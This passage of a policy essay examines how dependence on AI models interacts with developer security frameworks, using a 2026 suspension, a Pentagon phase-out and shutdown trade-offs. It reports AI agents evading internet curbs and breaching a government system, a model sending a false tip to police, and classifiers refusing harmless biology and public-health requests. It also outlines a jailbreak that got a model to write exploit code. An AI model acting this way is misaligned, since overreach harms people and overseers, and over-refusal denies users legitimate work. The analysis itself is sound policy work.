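Developers already partly meet a few duties. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That year, OpenAI offered customers who paid to reserve capacity a 99.9% uptime agreement, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Both companies also publish status pages, and OpenAI's account of the July 2026 outage included most of the information an operator would need afterwards.

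The contracts commit the companies to much less than their promises suggest. The standard commercial terms that both companies published in 2025 offered the service "as is" and generally capped liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. A hospital network that paid $200,000 a year could therefore recover only about $200,000, however much harm an outage caused. Large customers can negotiate better terms, but those contracts are mostly private.

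In November 2025, Anthropic also promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Stored weights are useful for research and could help the company bring a model back, but customers can't send requests to a model that is only stored. The promise doesn't cover insolvency, since the minimum period ends with the company.

Status pages have a similar limit. They publish the same message for everyone, and a hospital sees it only if someone is watching the page or has signed up for alerts. They also reflect the developer's view of what is serious, as when OpenAI rated its September 2026 incident "minor". A developer designing incident reports for dependent operators would send each report to a named person and state whether to switch to the fallback.

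### The hospital network with a four-hour limit

Suppose the invented network of eight hospitals adds another service that runs on the same model. The model reads laboratory results and alerts doctors to the urgent ones. The network can tolerate four hours without these alerts. If they stop, laboratory staff can phone doctors with the urgent results. They need an hour to organise this and can keep it up for three days. Testing a replacement model takes three weeks.

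The four-hour tolerance determines how fast an incident report has to arrive. If the duty manager takes half an hour to decide, the time left to learn of the fault is:

4 hours − 1 hour to start phoning − 0.5 hours to decide = 2.5 hours

If the developer promises to alert the network within 30 minutes of finding a fault, it has two hours to find the fault. That is easily enough for an outage, which the hospitals would probably notice first. It would have been far too little time for Claude's bugs in 2025, which took weeks to resolve.

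To catch silent faults, the network needs to run its own tests with known answers, such as rechecking 20 old results every hour. Suppose a fault spoils 16% of answers at random, the share that the worst of those bugs affected at its peak. All 20 tests would miss it only about 3% of the time (0.84²⁰), so the network would usually catch it within the hour. If a fault spoiled only 1% of answers, 20 tests would miss it about 82% of the time, so the network would need many more tests.

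| Duty | What the developer can do alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Map | List its own clouds, data centres and network providers | The network must say that urgent alerts run on the model |
| Impact tolerance | Promise a time for restoring service | Only the network can decide that four hours is the limit |
| Tested fallbacks | Practise moving the service to another region | Laboratory staff must practise phoning results |
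| Notice | Announce changes and keep the old version running meanwhile | The network must start its tests in time |
| Portability | Export the network's instructions and records | A second supplier needs spare capacity, and the network must test its model |
| Incident reports | Alert the duty manager directly | The network must keep the contact details up to date |
| Insolvency | Set aside the reserve | An administrator or successor must keep the service running |

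The developer can give notice and report incidents almost alone, and these duties are also among the cheapest. The map, the fallbacks and portability also require work from the hospitals, and the developer's part doesn't protect patients if the hospitals neglect theirs. For example, if the developer takes five hours to move the service to another region, it misses the four-hour limit, and only hospital staff using telephones can prevent harm.

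When a developer retires a model, its most important duty is to give notice. With 60 days' notice, the network can wait up to 39 days before starting its three weeks of tests. Without notice, the hospitals would have no acceptable service for the 18 days between the end of phoning and the end of the tests. The developer could prevent this by keeping the old model running, or the network could test a second supplier's model in advance, as long as that supplier is still working and has room for eight more hospitals.

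## When should a model that others depend on be switched off?

If the developer in the hospital example found that its model was dangerous, it might not be able to give 60 days' notice before switching it off. A developer that promised both to be able to stop a dangerous model at once, as the narrow conception requires, and to keep the hospitals' service running, as the broad conception requires, would sometimes have to break one of those promises.

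How often that happens depends on the danger, because switching off a model helps much more against some threats than others.

| Danger | What switching off achieves | A less disruptive step |
|---|---|---|
| A thief already has the weights | Almost nothing, since the thief's copy keeps running | Keep serving customers and close the route the thief used |
| One customer misuses the model | Stops that customer along with everyone else | Close the account |
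| Many people know how to get dangerous help from it | Stops further misuse through the developer | Block that kind of request |
| An agent acts beyond its authority | Stops the agent, if it runs on the developer's servers | Take away its tools, so that it can advise but not act |
| Someone has altered the model | Stops the bad answers | Go back to a clean version |

The conflict is sharpest when the less disruptive step isn't ready or nobody trusts it, as happened with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

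### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber-defence. On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models with immediate effect, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

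The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The concern turned out to be a jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and found all of them could produce the same demonstration. If so, the suspension removed very little danger. But this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the suspension lifted, and officials may have feared that the same jailbreak would unlock more of the model's capabilities.

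Customers had almost no notice. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern on a Friday. Willison (2026) was already quoting the company's announcement at 9:01 pm in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. A script that called the model about once a minute recorded the cut-off at 9:59 pm, about 3 am on Saturday in London. Customers who saw the announcement straight away had at least 58 minutes, and nobody can have had much more than four and a half hours.

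Anthropic's other models stayed available. In its own apps, new conversations moved to another model, usually Opus 4.8. The Estonian report *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida*, from am.ee, says that conversations already running on Fable 5 ended with an error and that requests through the API failed. The API's error message included an instruction to use Opus 4.8 instead. A programmer could make that change in minutes, but unattended software running overnight would have stopped.

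The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, although customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited a little longer.

There seems to be no published record of the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 harming a hospital, bank or utility, although Britain's AI minister said it had affected customers in the UK and the US. CX Today's *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity* quotes only a warning that it could have far-reaching consequences for critical infrastructure. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* points out that Fable 5 had been live for only three days, which limited the immediate impact. No organisation had had time to dismiss staff or forget its old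 methods. The case shows that a government can remove a model overnight, but it is weak evidence of what would happen to a service that had relied on one for years.

Even three days could be enough for shallow reliance on a model to develop. National Law Review warns about software that automatically adopts the latest model. A company using such software might have been running on Fable 5 without anyone there deciding to use it.

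### The Pentagon's seven months

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, provides better evidence about a model that has had time to become established. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that could endanger government systems.

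The Pentagon had to replace special versions of Claude for national-security users, as well as contractors' products that used Claude. One of these products was Maven, a platform run by the software company Palantir that the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence. In March, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start replacing the tools being used in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

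The Pentagon was slow to remove the last of Anthropic's software. The Russian report *Угроза нацбезопасности США почти устранена* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, saying in late August that over 90% of it was gone. Staff were replacing it gradually to avoid disrupting complex systems. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Michael still put the figure at about 90% two weeks later. On 5 October, 220 days after the ban and more than a month past the deadline, the department confirmed that it had stopped using Claude.

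Accounts differ on how much the department still used Claude shortly before it stopped. Michael said in September that Maven had switched "months ago", but people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department was still using Claude, including in operations against Iran, the week before it confirmed the end of its use. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official, said the delay showed that such tools are "not just plug and play", according to the BBC story *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, published by MyJoyOnline.

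None of this proves that a military operation would have failed without Claude. Staff may have kept using it partly because it was still available, and classified networks are harder to change than most. But the Pentagon had a large budget and several rival suppliers eager to help, and Anthropic had offered to assist with the handover. A hospital network would have fewer resources, so a three-week estimate for testing a replacement could easily be too short. Michael said that relying on one model was a mistake, regardless of the dispute.

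### A stop button can look like a supply-chain risk

The courts have disagreed about the designation. On 27 August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) also found that the company didn't meet one law's definition of a supply-chain risk. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation under another law, by two votes to one. Anthropic has challenged that ruling, but the designation still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

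Anthropic had trained Claude to decline certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the appeals court's majority accepted that a "critical defense system" using Claude might therefore "fail to engage". The law doesn't require the supplier to have a bad motive. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* argues that the government could now designate almost any supplier that can cut off access or send out updates as a supply chain risk.

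Safety frameworks require developers to have those same powers. A regulator may consider a model safer because its developer can restrict it within an hour, while a customer that runs an essential service may consider it riskier for the same reason, and both can be right.

The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no access to the Pentagon's version of Claude once it was running in a national-security system. Anthropic therefore couldn't cut off the Pentagon during the dispute, but it also couldn't have stopped the model if the model had turned out to be dangerous. When a customer runs the model, the customer also has to be able to shut it down, know when to do so and learn quickly of any danger the developer discovers.

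A developer may not have the final say over whether its model stays available, either. Three days before his department's ban, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions.

### Stopping before anyone depends on the model

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026, after the incidents with its agents, were much less disruptive. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had halted, for two weeks, one type of training meant to prepare its latest models for release. In September OpenAI announced a wider pause of its most capable models. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), this pause included "inference with tool-use", which means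 running a model that can act through other software.

Read literally, that phrase could cover customers' agents, but news reports treated the announcement as a pause in training, and no known report describes customers losing a service. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters. Customers may have been disappointed, but none had built a service on it.

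Withdrawing a model takes away something people already use, whereas pausing training delays a benefit. Even someone who cares only about continuity therefore has a strong reason to put the hardest safety tests before release. Testing doesn't remove the need for a way to switch a model off, because people discovered the Fable 5 jailbreak after thousands of hours of testing.

### Two conflicts that exist without an emergency

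Every data centre that can take over when another fails needs its own copy of the weights, which gives thieves another target. Suppose sites fail as often, and as independently, as the two AI suppliers in the earlier example. A second site then cuts downtime from 88 hours a year to less than one. If each site also has an independent 1% chance a year of having the weights stolen, adding the second raises the yearly chance of theft from 1% to about 2%. A third site raises it to about 3% and saves less than one more hour of downtime a year. With these invented numbers, the second copy is worth the added risk, but the third isn't.

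A developer could instead keep its most dangerous model at a few isolated sites and run a weaker model for hospitals at many sites, since reading laboratory results presumably doesn't require the ability to break into computers. But the same weights often contain both useful and dangerous abilities. Because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, someone who stole Fable's weights would get much the same abilities as Mythos, without Anthropic's separate filters.

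A hospital wants a model to keep behaving as it did when the hospital tested it, but a developer that learns of a jailbreak wants to change the safeguards that day. Keeping the hospital on the same model version doesn't resolve this, because many safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and can change even when the model doesn't.

When Fable 5 returned, it had a new classifier that Anthropic admitted would block more harmless requests during routine coding. Some users also complained that the model refused basic questions about biology, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Such errors affect some customers more than others. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, which was using the ordinary commercial model. A filter that wrongly blocks one request in a thousand overall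 may block a far larger share at a laboratory that works on dangerous infections. Before switching on a new filter, a developer could test it on requests from essential services, without actually blocking any, and count how many it would have blocked. This test takes hours or days, and the developer may not have that much time.

### Falling back to an older model

Anthropic's main remedy in June was to send people to Opus 4.8, an older model with a longer track record. This takes little effort and works well for services that used the newer model only because it was slightly better.

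Gartner advises companies not to leave the choice of replacement model to the supplier's automatic fallback. An older model may give worse answers, refuse different things or use software tools differently. Gartner says people may have to take back work that the older model can't do. A hospital would need to test the older model in advance, and the developer would need enough spare chips to run it for everyone at once.

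The older model may pose the same danger. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws as Fable 5 and write the same exploit, so moving everyone to Opus 4.8 made sense as a safety measure only if the jailbreak might have unlocked other abilities that Opus 4.8 lacked.

### Removing only the dangerous function

A narrower response is to block the dangerous requests and leave everything else running. A filter on hacking requests would barely affect the hospital in the example. Anthropic says its new classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that users are told when their request has been passed to Opus 4.8.

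The weakness is how long this takes. The government didn't lift its controls until 18 days after the order. A developer could prepare a crude filter in advance that blocks everything related to cybersecurity, switch it on within minutes and refine it later. The filter would also stop companies from using the model to defend their own networks, because finding a flaw to repair it looks much like finding one to exploit. Even that filter wouldn't have satisfied the June order, which restricted who could use the models rather than what they could use them for.

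Filters work poorly against an agent that evades its limits, because it may be using the same planning and problem-solving abilities that make it useful. Taking away its tools is more reliable. For example, a scheduling agent without tools could still suggest changes for staff to enter by hand. This fails when staff can't keep up, or when the service requires the agent to act directly.

### Agreeing in advance when to stop

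In June, the government and Anthropic had no shared standard for judging how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes a user beyond what other tools can do.
- **Breadth:** how many kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little skill and effort an attacker needs to use it.
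- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn of it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low for capability gain and breadth. The company would start countering the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed how serious they were.

A scale like this would make sudden decisions more predictable, but it wouldn't settle disputes about the facts or bind a government. Anthropic wants the law to set out a process for the government to block unsafe models on clear technical grounds. The draft scale also applies only to jailbreaks, not to an agent that goes too far without any prompting.

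Its biggest omission is the harm of turning the model off. All four criteria measure only the danger of leaving it on, so a jailbreak would get the same score whether the model wrote advertisements or sorted emergency calls.

A fuller rule would have to weigh how long users would go without an acceptable service. For the hospital network's alerts for urgent laboratory results, the gap would be 18 days if the developer withdrew the model without notice. If the developer gave *n* days' notice, up to 18, and tests started at once, the gap would be 18 − *n* days.

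Each day of notice therefore prevents one day without alerts but exposes the public to one more day of danger. If both harms stay the same from day to day, the developer should stop at once if a day of danger is worse than a day without alerts, and otherwise wait the full 18 days. A compromise such as nine days makes no sense under that assumption. In practice, the danger may grow as a jailbreak spreads, and estimates of it will be rough. When the possible harm is a catastrophe, even a small daily probability can justify stopping immediately.

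The developer can improve on both options by closing the model to the public and keeping it open for a short list of essential services it has already checked. The government allowed something similar when it let selected US organisations have Mythos 5 back first. If the problem is a jailbreak, this removes most of the danger, because few attackers work for essential services such as hospital laboratories. Restricting access doesn't work if the model itself is acting dangerously, and it requires the developer to know who those customers are before the emergency. Under the June order, even an approved list of American hospitals might not have been enough, because the ban also covered foreign nationals on their staff.

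## Should developers, customers or governments guard against dependence?

Someone has to list the essential services that could keep access to a dangerous model in an emergency, and someone has to pay for the fallbacks and drills. Writing these jobs into developers' security frameworks would stretch the meaning of "security". Scholars of international relations have argued about how broadly to define that word since the early years of the Cold War.

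### Security for whom, from what and at what cost

In *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol* (1952), the political scientist Arnold Wolfers defined security objectively as the absence of threats to things a nation already values, and subjectively as the absence of fear that someone will attack them. A country can therefore feel safe when it is in danger, or afraid when it is not. Wolfers also warned that people could use the phrase "national security" to make any policy they favoured sound attractive.

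David Baldwin's *The Concept of Security* (1997) reworded the definition of security as "a low probability of damage to acquired values", which includes damage that no attacker causes. Baldwin gives the example of building codes, which can't prevent earthquakes but make damage from them less likely. A hospital's paper system likewise can't prevent an outage, but it makes harm from one less likely.

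Baldwin thought that anyone who uses the word "security" should be ready to answer seven questions. The answers depend on whether a developer's framework is conceived narrowly or broadly.

| Baldwin's question | Narrow framework | What a broad framework adds |
|---|---|---|
| Security for whom? | The developer and the public | People served by organisations that run on the model |
| For which values? | Lives, property, control of the model | Essential services that keep working |
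| How much? | Security levels and capability thresholds | Impact tolerances |
| From what threats? | Theft, misuse, the model's own actions | Outage, withdrawal, loss of skill |
| By what means? | Guarding weights, refusing requests, pausing | Notice, fallbacks, drills |
| At what cost? | Slower research and releases | Spare capacity, and sometimes a slower shutdown |
| Over what period? | While the model is dangerous | While services rely on it |

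Baldwin also argued against treating security as a goal that outranks all others. Each addition to security is worth less than the last, so a developer should compare how much protection its next million dollars would buy against theft with how much it would buy against outages. A framework that covers only theft and misuse leaves out this comparison.

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe "securitization", in which a speaker presents an issue as a threat to something's survival. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can take emergency measures that ordinary politics would not allow. They therefore see security mostly as a failure of normal politics, and would rather move issues back into ordinary debate.

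The US order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, for which officials cited national security without giving details, fits this description well. If a government also saw a model's availability as a security matter, it might force a developer to keep a dangerous model running. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic suggests that this is plausible.

The worry applies less to a framework that a company writes or a legislature debates, because adding a duty to a list is much less dangerous than creating an emergency power, even if both are called security. Engineers have also treated availability as a security aim for decades without declaring any emergencies.

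Roland Paris had a more practical objection to broad concepts. In 1994 the United Nations Development Programme had promoted "human security", which covered seven areas, including food, health, the environment and politics. In *Human Security: Paradigm Shift or Hot Air?* (2001), Paris argued that an idea that includes almost every kind of harm can't help officials decide which to tackle first. The concept's vagueness did help hold together a coalition of governments and campaigners who wanted different things.

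"AI resilience" has the same problem, since experts can't agree on what it means. But Paris also criticised people who shortened the list of human-security threats without explaining why some harms should stay on it, and narrow frameworks are open to the same criticism. RAND began with model weights partly because they are easier to guard. That is a good reason for a research project to start there, but how easily something can be guarded is a poor guide to which harms matter most.

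### A change of name in Britain

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. Critics, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, objected that the narrower remit would leave many harms to people and society unaddressed.

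Both sides were partly right. The government did change the institute's scope by dropping bias, and it announced this together with the new "security" name. But the institute's research agenda, published a few months later, still included work on "societal resilience", so the institute continued to cover some harms to society under its new name.

By late 2026, ministers were also using the word "security" to cover dependence. According to ITPro, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan called Britain's reliance on foreign technology "a question of national security, also a question of democratic power". Within two years, the government had used "security" both to narrow and to widen its interests, much as Wolfers would have predicted.

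### The case for narrow frameworks

Security teams have limited time, and some are still getting the basics wrong. *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026), published on 16 November by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, blames the year's breaches on large companies that neglected basic precautions when they tested models on systems connected to the internet. The companies monitored those tests so poorly that they missed most of the incidents until long afterwards. Two months earlier, *EFF to Lawmakers* (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026) had urged legislators to concentrate on immediate, demonstrated risks and on gaps in existing law. Someone who agrees could add that a company that can't contain its own test agents shouldn't promise hospitals uninterrupted service.

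EFF's standard doesn't clearly favour the narrow list, though. Outages have happened many times, but nobody has publicly confirmed that an intruder stole a frontier model's weights. The standard would exclude a national emergency caused by dependence, because that is still a prediction. Keeping servers running and looking for spies probably compete more for money and directors' attention than for staff time, because mostly different people do the two jobs.

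A developer can't test before release for dependence that develops later. This is one argument for California's closed list of causes, and it applies here too. If a company promises something it can't measure, either the promise has no practical effect or the company risks being sued over it.

This is a good reason to keep a general promise of "resilience" out of a framework, but not to leave out outages, whose length is easy to measure. Like resilience, the threats on the narrow list aren't especially easy to measure, as the low scores SaferAI's researchers gave companies for defining acceptable risk show.

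Developers are poorly placed to plan fallbacks for their customers because they know little about triage, payments or water treatment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals, recommends that governments require developers, model hosts, companies that build products on the models, and users to each secure the systems they control. Under that rule, a hospital would be responsible for its own fallback for when its AI fails.

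The rule is sensible, but the developer still has some responsibility. It controls the release schedule and the servers, decides when to retire a model, and can give notice of a change without any medical knowledge.

A developer that maps its critical customers gains power over them, because it knows which ones can't leave. It could charge those customers more. It could also refuse to supply any service without an approved fallback, and so decide which hospitals may use AI. EFF has a related worry about governments. In testimony to Congress in June, Guariglia (2026) urged caution about AI in national security and cybersecurity, where it can amplify threats to civil liberties.

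A regulator could reduce the danger by holding the map, as EU financial supervisors do with banks' registers of suppliers. The developer would receive only what it needs in an emergency, such as a contact and how quickly service must be restored. The developer might still infer much from a customer's traffic, and the regulator would gain power. Even so, the map seems safer with a public body that answers to courts and voters than with a supplier that has a commercial interest.

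### The case for broad frameworks

**Customers can't see or control the model.** A bank can inspect its own software, but it learns about a fault in a rented model only when the developer discloses it or the answers are visibly wrong. The people affected by a developer's tests know even less. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* describes two such cases, though its author runs a security company that would benefit from more concern about them. It reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after OpenAI's agents breached a government system, and that Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia.

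Large customers could guard against some of the risks of dependence by contract, but a rural clinic has to accept the standard terms, and a patient isn't a party to the contract. A law requiring disclosure could help them without any change to a security framework, so this argument supports a duty to disclose more strongly than it supports putting that duty in any particular document.

**Developers don't bear the full cost of failure.** Nevo makes this point about attacks, and it also applies to outages because developers' standard contracts cap their liability. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Public agencies and industry bodies set up these regimes because they believed market forces alone would not produce enough protection.

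However, developers lose more business over some failures than others. Customers notice an outage at once and can leave, but they may never hear of a theft. The case for outside pressure is therefore probably weaker for short outages than for theft, and stronger for rare, long failures that no customer thinks to ask about. Hospitals don't bear all the harm from a failure either, because much of it falls on patients, which supports duties for customers as well as developers.

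**Dependence is hard to reverse** because people retire, training courses close and suppliers of older systems go out of business. These losses can begin before AI takes over the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". A firm that expects to automate a job has less reason to train anyone to do it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes automation more necessary.

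During its seven-month departure from Claude, the Pentagon moved much of the work to other companies' models. This shows that a large, determined customer can change suppliers, but not that it can go back to working without AI, which is much harder.

### When a whole society depends on AI

Kulveit and colleagues take the problem far beyond outages. They worry less about institutions that depend on AI than about institutions that no longer depend on people. Their argument has six steps:

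1. Economies, governments and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way partly by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought.
3. If AI does that work instead, people lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful results, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
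5. Lost influence in one area spreads to others, for instance when companies use new wealth to shape laws.
6. In the end, people may be unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps even to meet basic needs.

Taxation shows how the second and third steps work. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work needs them to be productive and cooperative. If it lived on taxes from AI companies' profits instead, it would have less reason to listen to its citizens. It could share the profits with them, but they would then depend on the government for their income and have even less power over it.

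People as a whole could lose control even if no model were stolen, broken or disobedient and each system did exactly what its user asked, so a framework that checks one model at a time would find nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies that mostly fall to governments: human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue, and faster and more representative democratic processes. They expect limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps, because companies will try harder to get round a rule the more money it costs them. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), too, most of the proposed work concerns how society integrates AI and meets people's needs.

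Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario described by Kulveit and colleagues includes feedback that makes the loss of control worse but none that slows it down. In Jedlička's view, societies notice what is happening to them, and people organise, resist and change course, so society is unlikely to slide into catastrophe without serious opposition.

The criticism is fair, though Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that a state with advanced AI could predict unrest and stop it early. That argument is strongest once people have lost most of their leverage. Before then, workers can still strike and voters can still remove governments. Jedlička shows that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed.

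Kulveit and colleagues want to measure how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Developers could help by sharing suitably anonymised records of what customers use their models for.

### Defences outside the laboratories

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society should deal with catastrophic risk from AI mainly through resilience, meaning the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They reject the idea that safety depends mainly on controlling the most advanced models. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they expect AI to spread through society roughly as electricity and the internet did. In slides on the same work, which share its title, Narayanan puts the timescale at decades.

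One argument is that a model can't detect whether a user who requests a persuasive email wants to sell shoes or steal passwords, so email filters and alert staff have to provide much of the protection. The same limit applies to dependence, because a model can't detect whether the nurse who reads its advice could manage without it.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor developed the argument that trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Governments nevertheless find it easier to justify rules for a few AI companies than investment everywhere else. Stephen Downes, a writer on education technology, quotes three features that make an intervention extraordinary in this account: it restricts people because of harms they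 might cause, limits the freedom of people not directly responsible for a harm, and bypasses normal government. These features closely resemble Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's description of emergency measures.

Resilience is difficult because it needs action from far more people. A country may have five frontier developers but thousands of hospitals, water companies and councils, many of them short of money. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach also requires enough time. The surveys of UK financial firms show AI use rising much faster than their "decades" suggests, although use is only the first step towards dependence.

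The resilience view still leaves developers with some responsibilities. According to a review in the law journal Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws about harms AI already causes. Outages and sudden withdrawals are such harms, and a rule requiring developers to give notice would be as ordinary as the rules for phone companies. The case for resilience also doesn't depend on AI being normal. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects that premise but accepts that the policy conclusions may be correct, partly because a country needs strong defences even more if AI is unprecedented.

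### How practitioners rank the priorities

The field-wide agenda that Gekker and colleagues published in July 2026 is the best available evidence of what security specialists would do first. It defines AI security as the challenges and practices where cybersecurity and AI meet, such as protecting weights, checking whether models make cyberattacks worse and containing malicious agents. Withdrawal and loss of skill don't fit easily into that definition.

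The team invited 30 experts to early interviews and spoke to five. The interviews produced a list of about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added ideas and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each would take, and researchers counted the efforts already under way. The team then calculated:

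cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance, with a score of 46.89. A hub of security tools and training materials ranked first for cost-effectiveness, although it scored only 8.75 for importance. The one priority about effects on society ranked eighth for cost-effectiveness and scored 13.18 for importance. It would trace how AI hacking tools lead to harm of the kind the WannaCry attack did to Britain's health service in 2017. Because it concerns attacks, it wouldn't help a hospital whose supplier failed for some other reason.

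The gap between 46.89 and 13.18 exaggerates how much the scorers preferred the deterrence strategy to the project on society. Before averaging, the team converted marks of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so one top mark counts as much as ten marks of 4. The published averages and spreads closely fit four top marks from nine scorers for the deterrence strategy and one from 11 scorers for the project on society. If those counts are right, the original averages were 4.0 and about 3.5 out of 5, which is a modest preference from a small group.

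Some of those involved also disclosed a commercial interest in the results. Three work for Irregular, which helped design the study and sells security testing to AI companies. Specifications for top-level security testing ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Another co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for overseeing agents, and a framework for managing agents' risks ranked fourth. RAND asked its reviewers to look for such bias, and outside experts provided the scores, so the conflict is a reason to treat the list with caution but not to dismiss it.

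None of the 20 projects with published scores is mainly about outages or dependence. This is only weak evidence that practitioners consider them unimportant, because the team chose participants for their experience in AI, cybersecurity or policy and didn't look specifically for people who run essential services. The chapter on standards also goes beyond the agenda's definition by covering unintentional failures and listing redundancy among the aims.

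### Six threats and four tests

It is easier to assign responsibility for dependence one threat at a time than to treat it as a single thing that a framework must either include or leave out, as much of this dispute does. For each threat, the questions are whether the developer controls the cause, whether it knows something others can't find out, whether it can act more cheaply than anyone else, and whether an outsider can check that it has done the job.

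The question about cost comes from accident law, where Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that responsibility should often fall on whoever can avoid a harm most cheaply. The answers below are judgements, and several are open to dispute.

| Threat | Controls the cause? | Knows what others can't? | Acts most cheaply? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Mostly, except against the strongest states | Yes, though spy agencies know more about some thieves | Yes | Partly: auditors can test defences but may miss a theft |
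| Tampering | Yes for the model, no for a customer's own documents | Yes | Yes | Partly: logs are easy to check, hidden behaviour is not |
| Misuse | Partly, because the user decides to do harm | Partly: it sees requests but not always their purpose | Disputed | Partly: testers can try to get round the safeguards |
| Outage | Partly, along with its cloud supplier | It knows the cause, customers know the consequences | Disputed | Yes |
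| Withdrawal | Usually, unless a government orders it | Yes, if it has planned the date | Yes for notice, no for replacing the model | Yes |
| Loss of skill | Hardly | No | No | Only by watching the customer's staff |

Theft passes most of the tests, though not the test of control, which helps to explain why every framework in the earlier comparison includes it. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a company could reach RAND's level 3 in about a year and level 4 in two to three, while level 5 would take at least five years, with government help. Developers still include theft, so a framework can cover a threat that they don't fully control.

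Model withdrawal belongs in a security framework about as much as theft does, and compliance is easier to check. A developer usually knows months ahead when it will retire a model and can easily tell every customer. An order like the one in June 2026 is harder to handle, because Anthropic controlled neither the decision nor the timing. A framework could reasonably excuse a developer from giving notice in such a case, while still requiring it to keep an older model ready.

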